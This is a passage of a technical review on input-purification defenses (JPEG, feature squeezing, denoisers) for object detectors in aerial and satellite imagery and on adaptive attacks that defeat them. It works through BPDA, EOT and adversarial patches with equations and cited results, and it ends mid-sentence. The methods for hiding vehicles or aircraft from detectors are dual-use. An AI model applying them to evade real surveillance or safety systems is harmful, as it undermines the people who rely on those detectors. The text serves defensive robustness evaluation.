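# Denoising and purification defenses for object detectors in aerial and satellite imagery, and adaptive attacks on them

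## Overhead object detectors, input purifiers and the attackers they face

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. People use detectors on images from drones, aircraft and satellites to count cars for traffic monitoring, support disaster relief and find military equipment for analysts to inspect. Detectors are also easy to mislead. Someone who can compute how the network responds to each pixel can design a faint pattern over the whole image, or a printed sheet for the roof of a car, that makes the network miss objects a person would see.

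One group of defenses leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the image first. The cleaning step, called a purifier, may compress the image, filter it, redraw it with a generative model or cut a suspicious region out of it. An attacker who knows about the purifier could design an attack to get around it. It is hard to tell from the literature how serious this risk is for overhead imagery, because most defense research concerns image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, listed ten earlier surveys, only one of which covered object detection.

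### What a detector returns, and how researchers score it

For each object it finds, a detector returns the corner coordinates of a box, a score for how likely the box is to contain any object (the objectness), and a score for each class, such as aircraft, ship or bridge. Several aerial studies use objectness as the detector's confidence. The raw network proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so two steps remove the excess. One discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression, keeps only the most confident box when several overlap by more than a set amount. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a suppression threshold of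 0.4 IoU, both ordinary values.

A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labeled object by enough, often 0.5 IoU. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve this traces:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

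where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall after the $k$-th correct box, in descending order of confidence. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. Attack success rate (ASR) is cruder: of the objects detected before the attack, it is the share missed afterwards at a fixed threshold.

Suppose an invented scene holds four cars and a shed that the detector slightly mistakes for a car.

| Box | Confidence before the attack | Confidence after the attack |
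|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Car B | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Car C | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Car D | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Shed | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Before the attack, all four cars rank above the shed, so precision is 1 at every step and AP is 1.00. After it, car D ranks below the shed, so precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, and AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.95. But at a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports only car A, so ASR is 75 percent. The average confidence on cars has dropped from 0.825 to 0.40. AP barely moved because it depends on the order of the boxes, not on how high their scores are. If the evaluation had discarded boxes scoring below 0.5 before computing AP, AP would have been 0.25.

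Real measurements diverge just as widely. In *ARMOR*, a study of car detection in aerial footage, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) attacked a fine-tuned YOLOv3, part of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast detectors. Average confidence on the cars fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while AP fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector misses most of the cars, but the small drop in AP barely reflects this. Du and colleagues found AP and ASR hard to interpret for their purpose and proposed measures of the score itself, including the ratio of a car's mean objectness with a patch to its mean objectness without one.

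Results also depend on the choice of ground truth. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) used the detector's own output on unattacked images, at a confidence of 0.4 or more, as ground truth. Clean performance is then 100 percent by construction. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it leaves out objects the detector missed in the unattacked images, and the resulting AP is not comparable with one computed from human labels.

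### What is particular to overhead images

Objects in overhead images are usually small, and their size in pixels depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel and about 80 at 0.056 m per pixel. A detector may have to handle both sizes, because altitude, lens and sensor differ between image sources. A purifier that filters out fine detail may also remove part of a small object.

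Aerial and satellite images also contain many objects. DOTA, a standard labeled collection of them, has 188,282 objects in 2,806 images, or about 67 per image, according to Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. Some DOTA images are 4,000 pixels wide, too large for most detectors to process at once, so users cut them into tiles. Adhikari and colleagues used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Covering a 4,000 by 4,000 pixel image takes sixteen of these tiles, and a purifier placed in front of the detector has to run on each one.

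The viewpoint also changes the attack. A parked aircraft can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patch through the full circle while optimizing it, and the resulting patterns were mostly circular. Resolution limits the attacker as well. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this limit as $\rho = Rg/s$, the number of patch elements that span one image pixel, for a patch with $R$ elements across a side of $s$ meters at ground sample distance $g$. With 256 elements across a 2 m decal at 0.056 m per pixel, $\rho$ is 7.17. The camera therefore records the decal at roughly 36 by 36 pixels and averages away any finer texture.

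### Perturbations and patches

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the whole image. The attacker takes an image $x$ and adds $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, while $p = 2$ limits the square root of the summed squared changes. To find $\delta$, the attacker defines a loss $L$ that grows as the detector's errors get worse. The attacker then increases this loss in small steps, $x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x'_t, y))$, where $y$ is the correct output. After each step, the attacker adjusts the result to keep the change within the limit.

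Such an attacker must alter pixels after the camera has recorded them. For satellite imagery, this requires access to the downlink, the archive or the processing chain, which is a strong assumption. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly. They still defend these attacks as a test, arguing that a model that fails this well-defined problem will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

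An adversarial patch needs no access to the image. The attacker may do anything at all within a small region and nothing outside it:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot T(p).$$

Here $M$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch $p$ lies and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $T$ stands for the rotation, rescaling, lighting and noise that a printed patch undergoes on its way to the sensor. To make one pattern work under many conditions, the attacker averages the gradient over random draws of $T$, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The loss usually combines the highest objectness in the image, which the attacker wants low, with a penalty for colors a printer cannot reproduce and a smoothness penalty for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

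Adhikari and colleagues optimized small patches to hide aircraft in DOTA images from YOLOv2. A patch one tenth the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box, or 1 percent of its area, cut AP to 37.8 percent, while a random noise patch of the same size left it at 94.0 percent. Doubling the patch's width and height cut AP to 5.6 percent, but a noise patch of that size also lowered it to 52.3 percent, so much of the effect came from occlusion. They applied the patches only in software and did not test printed ones on real aircraft.

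Du and colleagues printed their patches on sheets of 1,189 by 841 mm, fixed them to car roofs, and filmed the cars from a balcony 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m. The detector's scores for two cars in a car park fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. Across all the conditions they tested, including patches laid around the car, the mean score fell to about 20 to 75 percent of its unpatched value, depending on the car, the light and the placement of the patches.

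Later work by Shrestha and colleagues is less alarming. They tested detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel, and compared each optimized decal with a control decal of the same size. No detector showed a net attack success above 0.026 after they subtracted the control's effect, because most of the raw success against detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle. A trial with printed decals found no transfer to the physical world, but it could only put an upper bound of 0.133 on the rate, so it doesn't rule out the 0.121 found in simulation. Their decals also had to fit a flat panel and a measured range of inks, which were tighter limits than Du and colleagues imposed. The physical threat is probably real at low altitude when the patch is large and the detector is known, but it is unproven under other conditions.

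The fair target for a purifier is the detector's score with a harmless patch in place. A harmless sheet of paper on a car roof lowers the detector's confidence a little, and a purifier cannot be expected to restore the part of the roof that the paper hides. Without this control, a reader cannot tell how much of the loss remaining after purification is due to the purifier.

### The purifier in front of the detector

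A compact notation for the defended system comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of image classifiers. With $g$ for the purifier and $f$ for a network that somebody has already trained, the system computes

$$\hat f(x) = f(g(x)), \qquad g(x) \approx x.$$

Here $f$ is the detector. If $g(x) \approx x$ for clean images, $f$ can work on the purifier's output without further training. To the extent that this condition fails, $f$ loses accuracy on clean images when the purifier is on. On an attacked image, the purifier has to bring $f(g(x'))$ back towards $f(x)$. A slight change may be enough to counter a faint perturbation, but a patch requires a drastic change in one region and none elsewhere, so the purifier also has to locate that region.

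Published purifiers fall into four families:

- Compression and squeezing discard fine detail by a fixed rule, as JPEG does when it rounds off high spatial frequencies, or as a reduction in the number of color levels does.
- Learned denoisers are networks, often autoencoders, that train on pairs of corrupted and clean images to output the clean one.
- Patch removal looks for a region that seems out of place, blanks it and sometimes fills the hole with content predicted from the surroundings, which is inpainting.
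- Generative regeneration redraws the image with a model of what natural images look like, most often a diffusion model that first adds noise and then removes it.

Input purifiers are all attractive because they don't require retraining the detector. This is useful to an operator who bought the detector without its training data, or who runs several detectors behind one purifier. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the detector on attacked images, so it needs data. Labeled overhead imagery is scarce. Wang and colleagues point out that each site has its own camera geometry, altitude and lighting, so somebody must annotate a matching set by hand. Their own two sets held 843 and 541 images. When they tried adversarial training by fine-tuning on so little data, it was unstable and performed badly in every setting.

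Purifiers can have this problem too. A JPEG encoder needs no training, but a denoiser or a generative model does. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative model needs around 10,000 images even when training starts from an existing model, though the images don't need bounding-box labels. A purifier trained on street photographs may alter a field of parked cars seen from above as if the image were corrupted.

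### Three levels of attacker

In every test of a purifier, the experimenter feeds an attacked image $x'$ to the full system and scores $f(g(x'))$. The tests differ in the function the attacker used to find $x'$.

A transfer attacker has no access to the detector $f$, so it raises the loss $L(f_s(x'), y)$ on a substitute detector $f_s$ and hopes that the attack also works on $f$. A detector-only attacker has access to $f$ and raises $L(f(x'), y)$, leaving out the purifier $g$. An adaptive attacker raises $L(f(g(x')), y)$, the loss of the whole pipeline. If $g$ has no usable derivative, the adaptive attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real $g$ in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If $g$ is random, the attacker can average over its draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

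Carlini and Wagner (2017) used similar levels of attacker knowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which tested networks that flag attacked images before an image classifier sees them. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defense, a limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of defense is in place and trains a copy to attack, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has all the defense's parameters. Under this scheme, the transfer attacker and the detector-only attacker both have zero knowledge of the purifier, however much they know about detectors.

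Transferred patches are an especially uncertain test of a defense, because they may fail even without one. Lian and colleagues found that a patch optimized against YOLOv2 lowered that detector's AP to 6.33 percent. The same patch left a detector built on the Swin Transformer, a different type of network, at 85.98 percent, compared with 89.05 percent under random noise of equal size. A purifier in front of the Swin detector would have appeared to withstand the attack, even though the patch had little effect on the undefended detector.

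A detector-only attack avoids that confusion, since it demonstrably works on $f$, but it reveals little about $g$. Suppose a purifier replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average, and an attacker may change any pixel by four brightness levels. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 averages to zero in every block and disappears, while a uniform +4 passes through unchanged. A search that never runs $g$ can't account for this difference. If the checkerboard hurts the bare detector more, the search will choose it, and the defended system will look safe even though other allowed changes could harm it. An adaptive attack runs the search on $f(g(x))$, which rules out the checkerboard and favors changes that survive purification. Only this kind of attack measures the purifier's own robustness.

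Carlini and colleagues call defense against non-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense, "necessary but not sufficient". They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A defender may keep random numbers secret, provided they are easy to replace and impossible to extract, but may not rely on keeping the method secret. An attacker's ignorance is a weak basis for trusting a purifier, because the common purifiers are public code and an attacker can optimize one patch against several of them. Assuming ignorance is still a fair way to estimate today's casual risk, since somebody who tapes a patch to a car roof probably does not know what software runs behind the camera. Wang and colleagues treat the transfer attack as the most practical one for this reason.

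A purifier that fails against an attacker who ignores it will also fail against one who accounts for it, so no stronger test is needed. A purifier that withstands the weaker attacker may still fail against the stronger one.

So a reader has to know which attack a paper ran, and labels such as "white-box" are unreliable. Athalye and colleagues use the term for an attacker with full access to the network and the defense, except for the random draws made at test time. Du and colleagues use it for complete knowledge of the detector, and Lian and colleagues use it for a patch tested on the same model used to generate it. Those two aerial studies use the term correctly because neither included a purifier, but in a paper about purifiers the same usage can describe a detector-only attack.

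The label "defense-aware" can also mislead. Wang and colleagues define their defense-aware attack as one that optimizes against the defense directly, but they did this only for ARMOR, which changes the detector's training and has no purifier. For the defenses they compared it with, including the JPEG-based SHIELD and the patch locator PAD, they reused a patch optimized against the fine-tuned detector alone, so those results come from detector-only attacks. They also mention BPDA, but they use the term for removing the detector's final activation function, not for approximating a purifier. SHIELD and PAD failed even against the weaker attack, with average confidence falling to between 0.14 and 0.30. If either had held up, the test would not have shown that it could withstand an attack optimized against it.

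Other papers use the same words literally. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a defense that flags an image if denoising changes its label. Its defense-aware attack, on a classifier of handwritten digits, included the denoiser in the search and accepted only images that kept the same label before and after denoising. Readers can tell which meaning a paper intends by checking whether $g$ appears in the expression the attacker optimized.

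Even that check can mislead if the optimization was poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness for image classifiers, and broke six completely and one partially under the defenses' own stated conditions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more, whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so each attack had to be fitted to its defense by hand.

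## JPEG compression and feature squeezing, and how an attack passes through them

Feature squeezing and JPEG compression are the easiest purifiers to adapt an attack to, because each follows a short, public rule. Researchers did most of the rigorous testing of these filters on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020. The attack methods they developed apply to any purifier, including those that protect aerial detectors.

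### Removing detail by a fixed rule

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that an image format can represent far more distinct pictures than a classifier needs. An attacker searches those pictures for one that causes an error, so a purifier that maps many of them to the same output leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

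Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a target of $i$ bits, the squeezer computes

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1}.$$

With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. A change of 0.3 then has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Most pixels in a scanned handwritten digit are in those ranges. Color photographs have more intermediate tones, so Xu and colleagues used four or five bits per color channel for them.

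A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, usually two or three pixels wide. This removes a lone white speck, which is never the median of its neighborhood, and keeps the edges of objects sharp. The filter is therefore suited to countering attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, which rounding does not undo.

For each small square of the image, non-local smoothing searches a larger surrounding area for similar squares and replaces the original with their weighted average. If the noise has a mean of zero, averaging cancels it out. The setting "11-3-4" means a search window of 11 by 11 pixels, squares of 3 by 3, and a filter strength of 4.

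Xu and colleagues ran these squeezers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, whose photographs they scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. They computed all the attacks against the classifier alone. The table gives classification accuracy in percent, averaged over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet.

| Squeezer | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, clean |
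|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 94.8 | 2.8 | 69.7 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 20.6 | 94.6 | 30.6 | 69.4 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 44.8 | 93.1 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 77.3 | 89.3 | 68.1 | 65.4 |
| Non-local, 11-3-4 | 53.0 | 91.2 | 57.1 | 65.4 |

Behind these averages, results vary widely by attack. On ImageNet, rounding to four bits restored accuracy to 84 percent against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Against the basic iterative method, which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit per pixel, the same squeezer reached only 4 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the size of the perturbation explains the difference. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the image so close to the original label that a little rounding is often enough to flip it back. An attacker who doesn't know about the squeezer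 may therefore still defeat much of it by perturbing the image more than is needed to fool the undefended classifier.

Xu and colleagues do not recommend a squeezer as a defense on its own. They point out that an attacker facing one-bit rounding can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks uniformly gray to a person, but the squeezer turns it into any black-and-white image the attacker chooses.

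### Squeezing as an alarm

What they do recommend is to run the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image and compare the results. If $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $g_1, g_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_k \,\lVert f(x) - f(g_k(x)) \rVert_1,$$

which runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. The system rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5 percent of clean training images would exceed it, which takes no knowledge of the attack.

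The best combinations of squeezers detected 98 percent of successful attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and 86 percent on ImageNet. Again, the attacker did not know about the squeezers. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported similar detection accuracies for the Carlini–Wagner attacks alone, with 98.80 percent on MNIST and 87.50 percent on CIFAR-10. Detection was again worse against cruder attacks. On CIFAR-10 it found only 21 percent of successful images from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step.

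Squeezing a detailed photograph can change the classifier's output even without an attack. On ImageNet the detection threshold had to be 1.21 out of a possible 2, and 8.3 percent of clean validation images were still flagged as adversarial. On MNIST a threshold of 0.0029 was enough, because squeezing a clean digit almost never changes the output.

An object detector returns a list of boxes rather than a single list of probabilities, so an operator would have to match boxes between the two runs before comparing them. The alarm may also warn an analyst that an image is suspect, but it does not reveal the hidden car.

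### JPEG and SHIELD

JPEG rounds too, but it rounds spatial frequencies instead of pixel values. The encoder separates brightness from color, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 pixel values $b(m,n)$ as weights on 64 wave patterns:

$$B(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{m=0}^{7}\sum_{n=0}^{7} b(m,n)\cos\frac{(2m+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)v\pi}{16},$$

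with $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C = 1$ otherwise. $B(0,0)$ is the weight of the flat pattern, and larger $u$ and $v$ mean finer waves. The encoder then divides each weight by a step size $Q(u,v)$ and rounds the result to an integer. The decoder multiplies by the step size again and inverts the transform, so each weight comes back as

$$\hat B(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{B(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

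JPEG generally uses larger steps for fine waves than for coarse ones, because people notice errors in fine waves less. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest one. A lower quality setting enlarges all the steps.

JPEG removes faint, fine-grained changes and lets smooth ones through. Adding 4 to every pixel of a flat gray block raises $B(0,0)$ by 4 × 64 / 8 = 32, which is exactly two steps, so the change passes through intact. If the change is instead a checkerboard of +4 and −4, its largest weight is about 26, on the finest pattern, and 26/99 rounds to zero. The other weights also round to zero, so the checkerboard disappears.

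Even fine-grained perturbations can survive JPEG compression. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which JPEG at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30 percent of successful one-step attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 gray levels.

The best-known defense built on JPEG is SHIELD, which *Shield* (2018) introduced for image classifiers. SHIELD divides the image into regions and compresses each one at a randomly chosen quality. It also retrains the classifier on compressed images, once for each of several quality levels, and has the resulting models vote. The paper reports that SHIELD eliminated up to 94 percent of black-box attacks and 98 percent of what it calls gray-box attacks on ImageNet. According to *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), the design relies on rounding having no usable derivative and on the random quality levels masking the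 gradient further. An operator who wants to leave a detector unchanged can use only the random compression, because the retraining and the vote both replace the model.

So SHIELD relies on two obstacles, rounding and randomness. Each has a standard answer.

### Differentiating through the purifier

An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the loss for the whole pipeline. By the chain rule, this is

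$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

An attacker who targets only the detector already computes the last factor, but at $x$ instead of $g(x)$. The purifier adds only $J_g$, the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel. If $g$ consists of smooth operations, the software used to train neural networks computes $J_g$ automatically, and the attacker runs the usual attack on a slightly longer network.

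For the purifier that averages 2×2 pixel blocks, multiplying by $J_g^{\top}$ replaces the gradient at each pixel with the mean gradient over its block, which removes the useless checkerboard component.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense similar to JPEG that can be attacked this way. It keeps only the largest DCT coefficients of an image, reconstructs the image from them, and passes it to a classifier trained on such reconstructions. Its designers claimed over 75 percent accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change 55 pixels, but the attacks they used to test it left out the compression. The claim was implausible because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to change the digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in a library with automatic differentiation and ran an existing attack, unmodified, on the compression and classifier together.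 The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defense.

A median filter is hardly more of an obstacle, because each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel and the gradient goes back only to that pixel. Rounding blocks the gradient because its output is constant between jumps, so $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product.

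### Rounding and BPDA

For such cases Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, which takes the missing derivatives from a smooth function $h$ that behaves roughly like $g$:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

Since $g(x) \approx x$ on clean images, the identity function $h(x) = x$ is nearly always a reasonable choice. $J_h$ is then the identity matrix and can be omitted. The attacker purifies the current image, computes the detector's gradient at the purified image, and uses it to update the unpurified image.

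Suppose a squeezer rounds gray levels to multiples of 32, and a car's score depends on one pixel through

$$\text{score} = 0.9 - 0.02\,\big(g(x) - 96\big).$$

At $x = 110$ the squeezer returns 96, so the score is 0.9. Moving the pixel to 109 or 111 doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is zero and a plain gradient attack stalls. BPDA with the identity gives a slope of −0.02 per level, so the attacker brightens the pixel. A step of 8 takes it to 118, which rounds to 128, and the score falls to 0.26. From $x = 100$ the same step reaches 108, which still rounds to 96, so the score stays at 0.9.

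| Starting level | Score with squeezer, before and after +8 | Score without squeezer, before and after +8 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.90 → 0.26 | 0.62 → 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.66 |

The squeezer blocked the change to one pixel and made the change four times as large on the other. If starting levels are spread evenly, a step of 8 crosses a rounding boundary a quarter of the time, and each crossing moves the output by 32. The average change in output is therefore 8 levels, the same as without the squeezer. But rounding does affect which pixels are most useful to attack. A pixel at 110 needs to rise by only 2 levels to cross a boundary, while one at 100 needs to rise by 12. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can target the many pixels in an image that are near a boundary.

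The attack must keep the real squeezer in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another. In the example, an attacker who left out the rounding would expect the step from 100 to lower the score by 0.16 and would never learn that the step had failed. Even with the real squeezer in the forward pass, the gradient is approximate, so individual steps are not exactly right and the search often needs more of them.

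Athalye and colleagues attacked five input transformations that another group had proposed for ImageNet classifiers: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG, and two that reconstruct the image from a random subset of its pixels or from pieces of clean images. The original evaluation had found over 60 percent accuracy for the strongest of them. EOT over the random crops was enough to defeat cropping and rescaling. BPDA defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG by replacing each transformation with the identity function on the backward pass. Accuracy for the strongest defense fell to 0 percent at the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, and the attack produced the attackers' chosen wrong label every time.

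"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports a closely related result for thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10. This defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records how many fixed levels the value exceeds, which is equivalent to rounding. When no pixel could change by more than 8 gray levels, the classifier kept 50 percent accuracy against an attack that the encoding's inventors had designed for this discrete input. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump, reduced accuracy to 0 percent. A version with adversarial training fell from 80 to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding, probably because the model had trained against an attack that was too weak.

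### Randomness and EOT

If the purifier draws a random setting $r$ each time it runs, an attacker who follows the gradient for one draw may end up with an image that works only for that draw. The remedy is EOT over the purifier's settings. At each step the attacker estimates the gradient of the average loss from $n$ fresh draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y\big).$$

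Against randomized JPEG, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA. For each draw, the attacker compresses the image with the real encoder at random quality levels, computes the detector's gradient at the compressed image, and passes it back through the compression unchanged. The attacker then averages these gradients to get the step. Athalye and colleagues used the same combination against the two transformations that were both random and non-differentiable.

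A large number of possible settings does not protect a defense, because the attacker only has to sample them. This would hold even if SHIELD chose among four quality levels for each of a hundred regions, which would give $4^{100}$ ways to compress one image. Another defense randomly resizes and pads ImageNet pictures. Its designers called an attack over many settings "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack, which used a small fixed group of settings, left 32.8 percent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues drew new settings at every step and reduced accuracy to 0 percent, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Against a third defense, which randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough.

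EOT can also fail when the attacker averages the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a defense that resembles the squeezing alarm. It adds random noise to the input and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores change too much. Its designers tried gradient attacks with EOT and detected most of them, because the attacks used the wrong objective. An attack that maximizes the classifier's error produces an unnaturally confident wrong answer, and the alarm detects the drop in confidence when the defense adds noise. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops close to the decision boundary, where noise flips the label and also triggers the alarm.

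Tramèr and colleagues instead took a clean image of another class and made the attacked image match that image's raw class scores. The model was as confident on the result as on an ordinary image, and its prediction was about as stable under noise. On CIFAR-10, the alarm detected 17 percent of these images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4 percent. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, the alarm detected none of the attacked images, although it still raised false alarms on clean ones.

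### Feature squeezing against attackers who know the rule

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing a year before BPDA. For rounding, they ran the search on the classifier without the squeezer and checked after every step whether the squeezed image also fooled the classifier. They restarted from many random points and kept the smallest change that worked. They attacked the median filter by writing a differentiable version and following gradients through the whole pipeline. To avoid triggering the alarm, they followed gradients through both the plain and the smoothed branch and accepted only images whose score stayed below the threshold.

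The attack succeeded on every image tried, up to 100 from each data set, with every configuration in the table. The figures are the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 by 3 for MNIST, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
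| Rounding and 2 by 2 median, with alarm | 4.76 | 0.601 |

A change of 0.945 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 4 gray levels per color value, and 0.214 is about 1. Rounding made the required change roughly four times as large, but still invisible. The median filter gave no protection, and on MNIST a 5 by 5 filter made the attack easier. It needed an average change of 0.612, less than half of what the undefended classifier required.

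These sizes are only upper bounds, so the squeezers are probably weaker than they appear in the table. On CIFAR-10, the attack on rounding, median and alarm combined needed a smaller change than the attack on rounding alone. An image that gets past the full system will usually fool the rounding branch too, so the search against rounding alone cannot have found the smallest change.

Xu and colleagues disputed the result in a later version of their paper. The test by He and colleagues had used an alarm threshold of 0.3076 from an earlier draft, while the final system for MNIST used 0.0029. With this stricter threshold and a better classifier, the same attack succeeded on 68 percent of images, and on 24 to 44 percent when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. Many of the altered digits were hard to recognize. When Xu and colleagues clipped the change to 0.3 per pixel, a common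 limit for MNIST, the success rate dropped to 1 percent or less. They also note that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, about 60 times as long as an attack on the classifier alone.

The objection about unrecognizable digits is fair, because an attack that destroys the picture does not count. But 68 percent is suspiciously low for an attacker who may change every pixel freely. Such an attacker could replace the picture of a 3 with an ordinary picture of a 7, which the classifier would label as a 7 and the alarm would pass about 96 percent of the time. A search that misses this solution a third of the time is a poor one, so its failure under the tighter limit of 0.3 is weak evidence for the defense. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) supports this conclusion by showing that stronger settings of existing attacks bypassed the joint alarm with little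 visible distortion. The longer running time is weak evidence too. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

Xu and colleagues also randomized the cutoff between black and white, drawing it from a normal distribution around 0.5, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who optimized over three cutoffs (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) brought it back up to 46.5 percent, though with larger changes to the image. Three fixed cutoffs are a weak approximation of EOT, much like the fixed group of settings that had failed against random resizing. A proper test would draw new cutoffs at every step of the attack.

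Combining filters did not stop attacks on feature squeezing either. He et al. also combined three unrelated methods of detecting adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and the average change needed to evade all of them rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Attacks on one method often worked on the others. For example, images computed against one of the three evaded the other two in 92 and 51 percent of cases.

### Signs of gradient masking

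These defenses all looked strong because the first attackers had no useful gradient, even though images that broke the system lay close to the originals. This is called gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defense's design can cause it. Rounding and numerical instability make gradients missing or wrong. Randomness makes a gradient valid for only one random draw. Long chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode, a problem that also arises with diffusion models.

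PixelDefend, an example of the last kind, redraws the image pixel by pixel with a generative model. Its paper claimed 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an end-to-end attack as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the long chain of computations, and accuracy fell to 9 percent. Their attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce, succeeded only 45 percent of the time. They also showed that the generator can produce digits that fool the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would pass these digits unchanged, but the actual defense projects images imperfectly, which disrupted that attack.

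A reader can often spot masking in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

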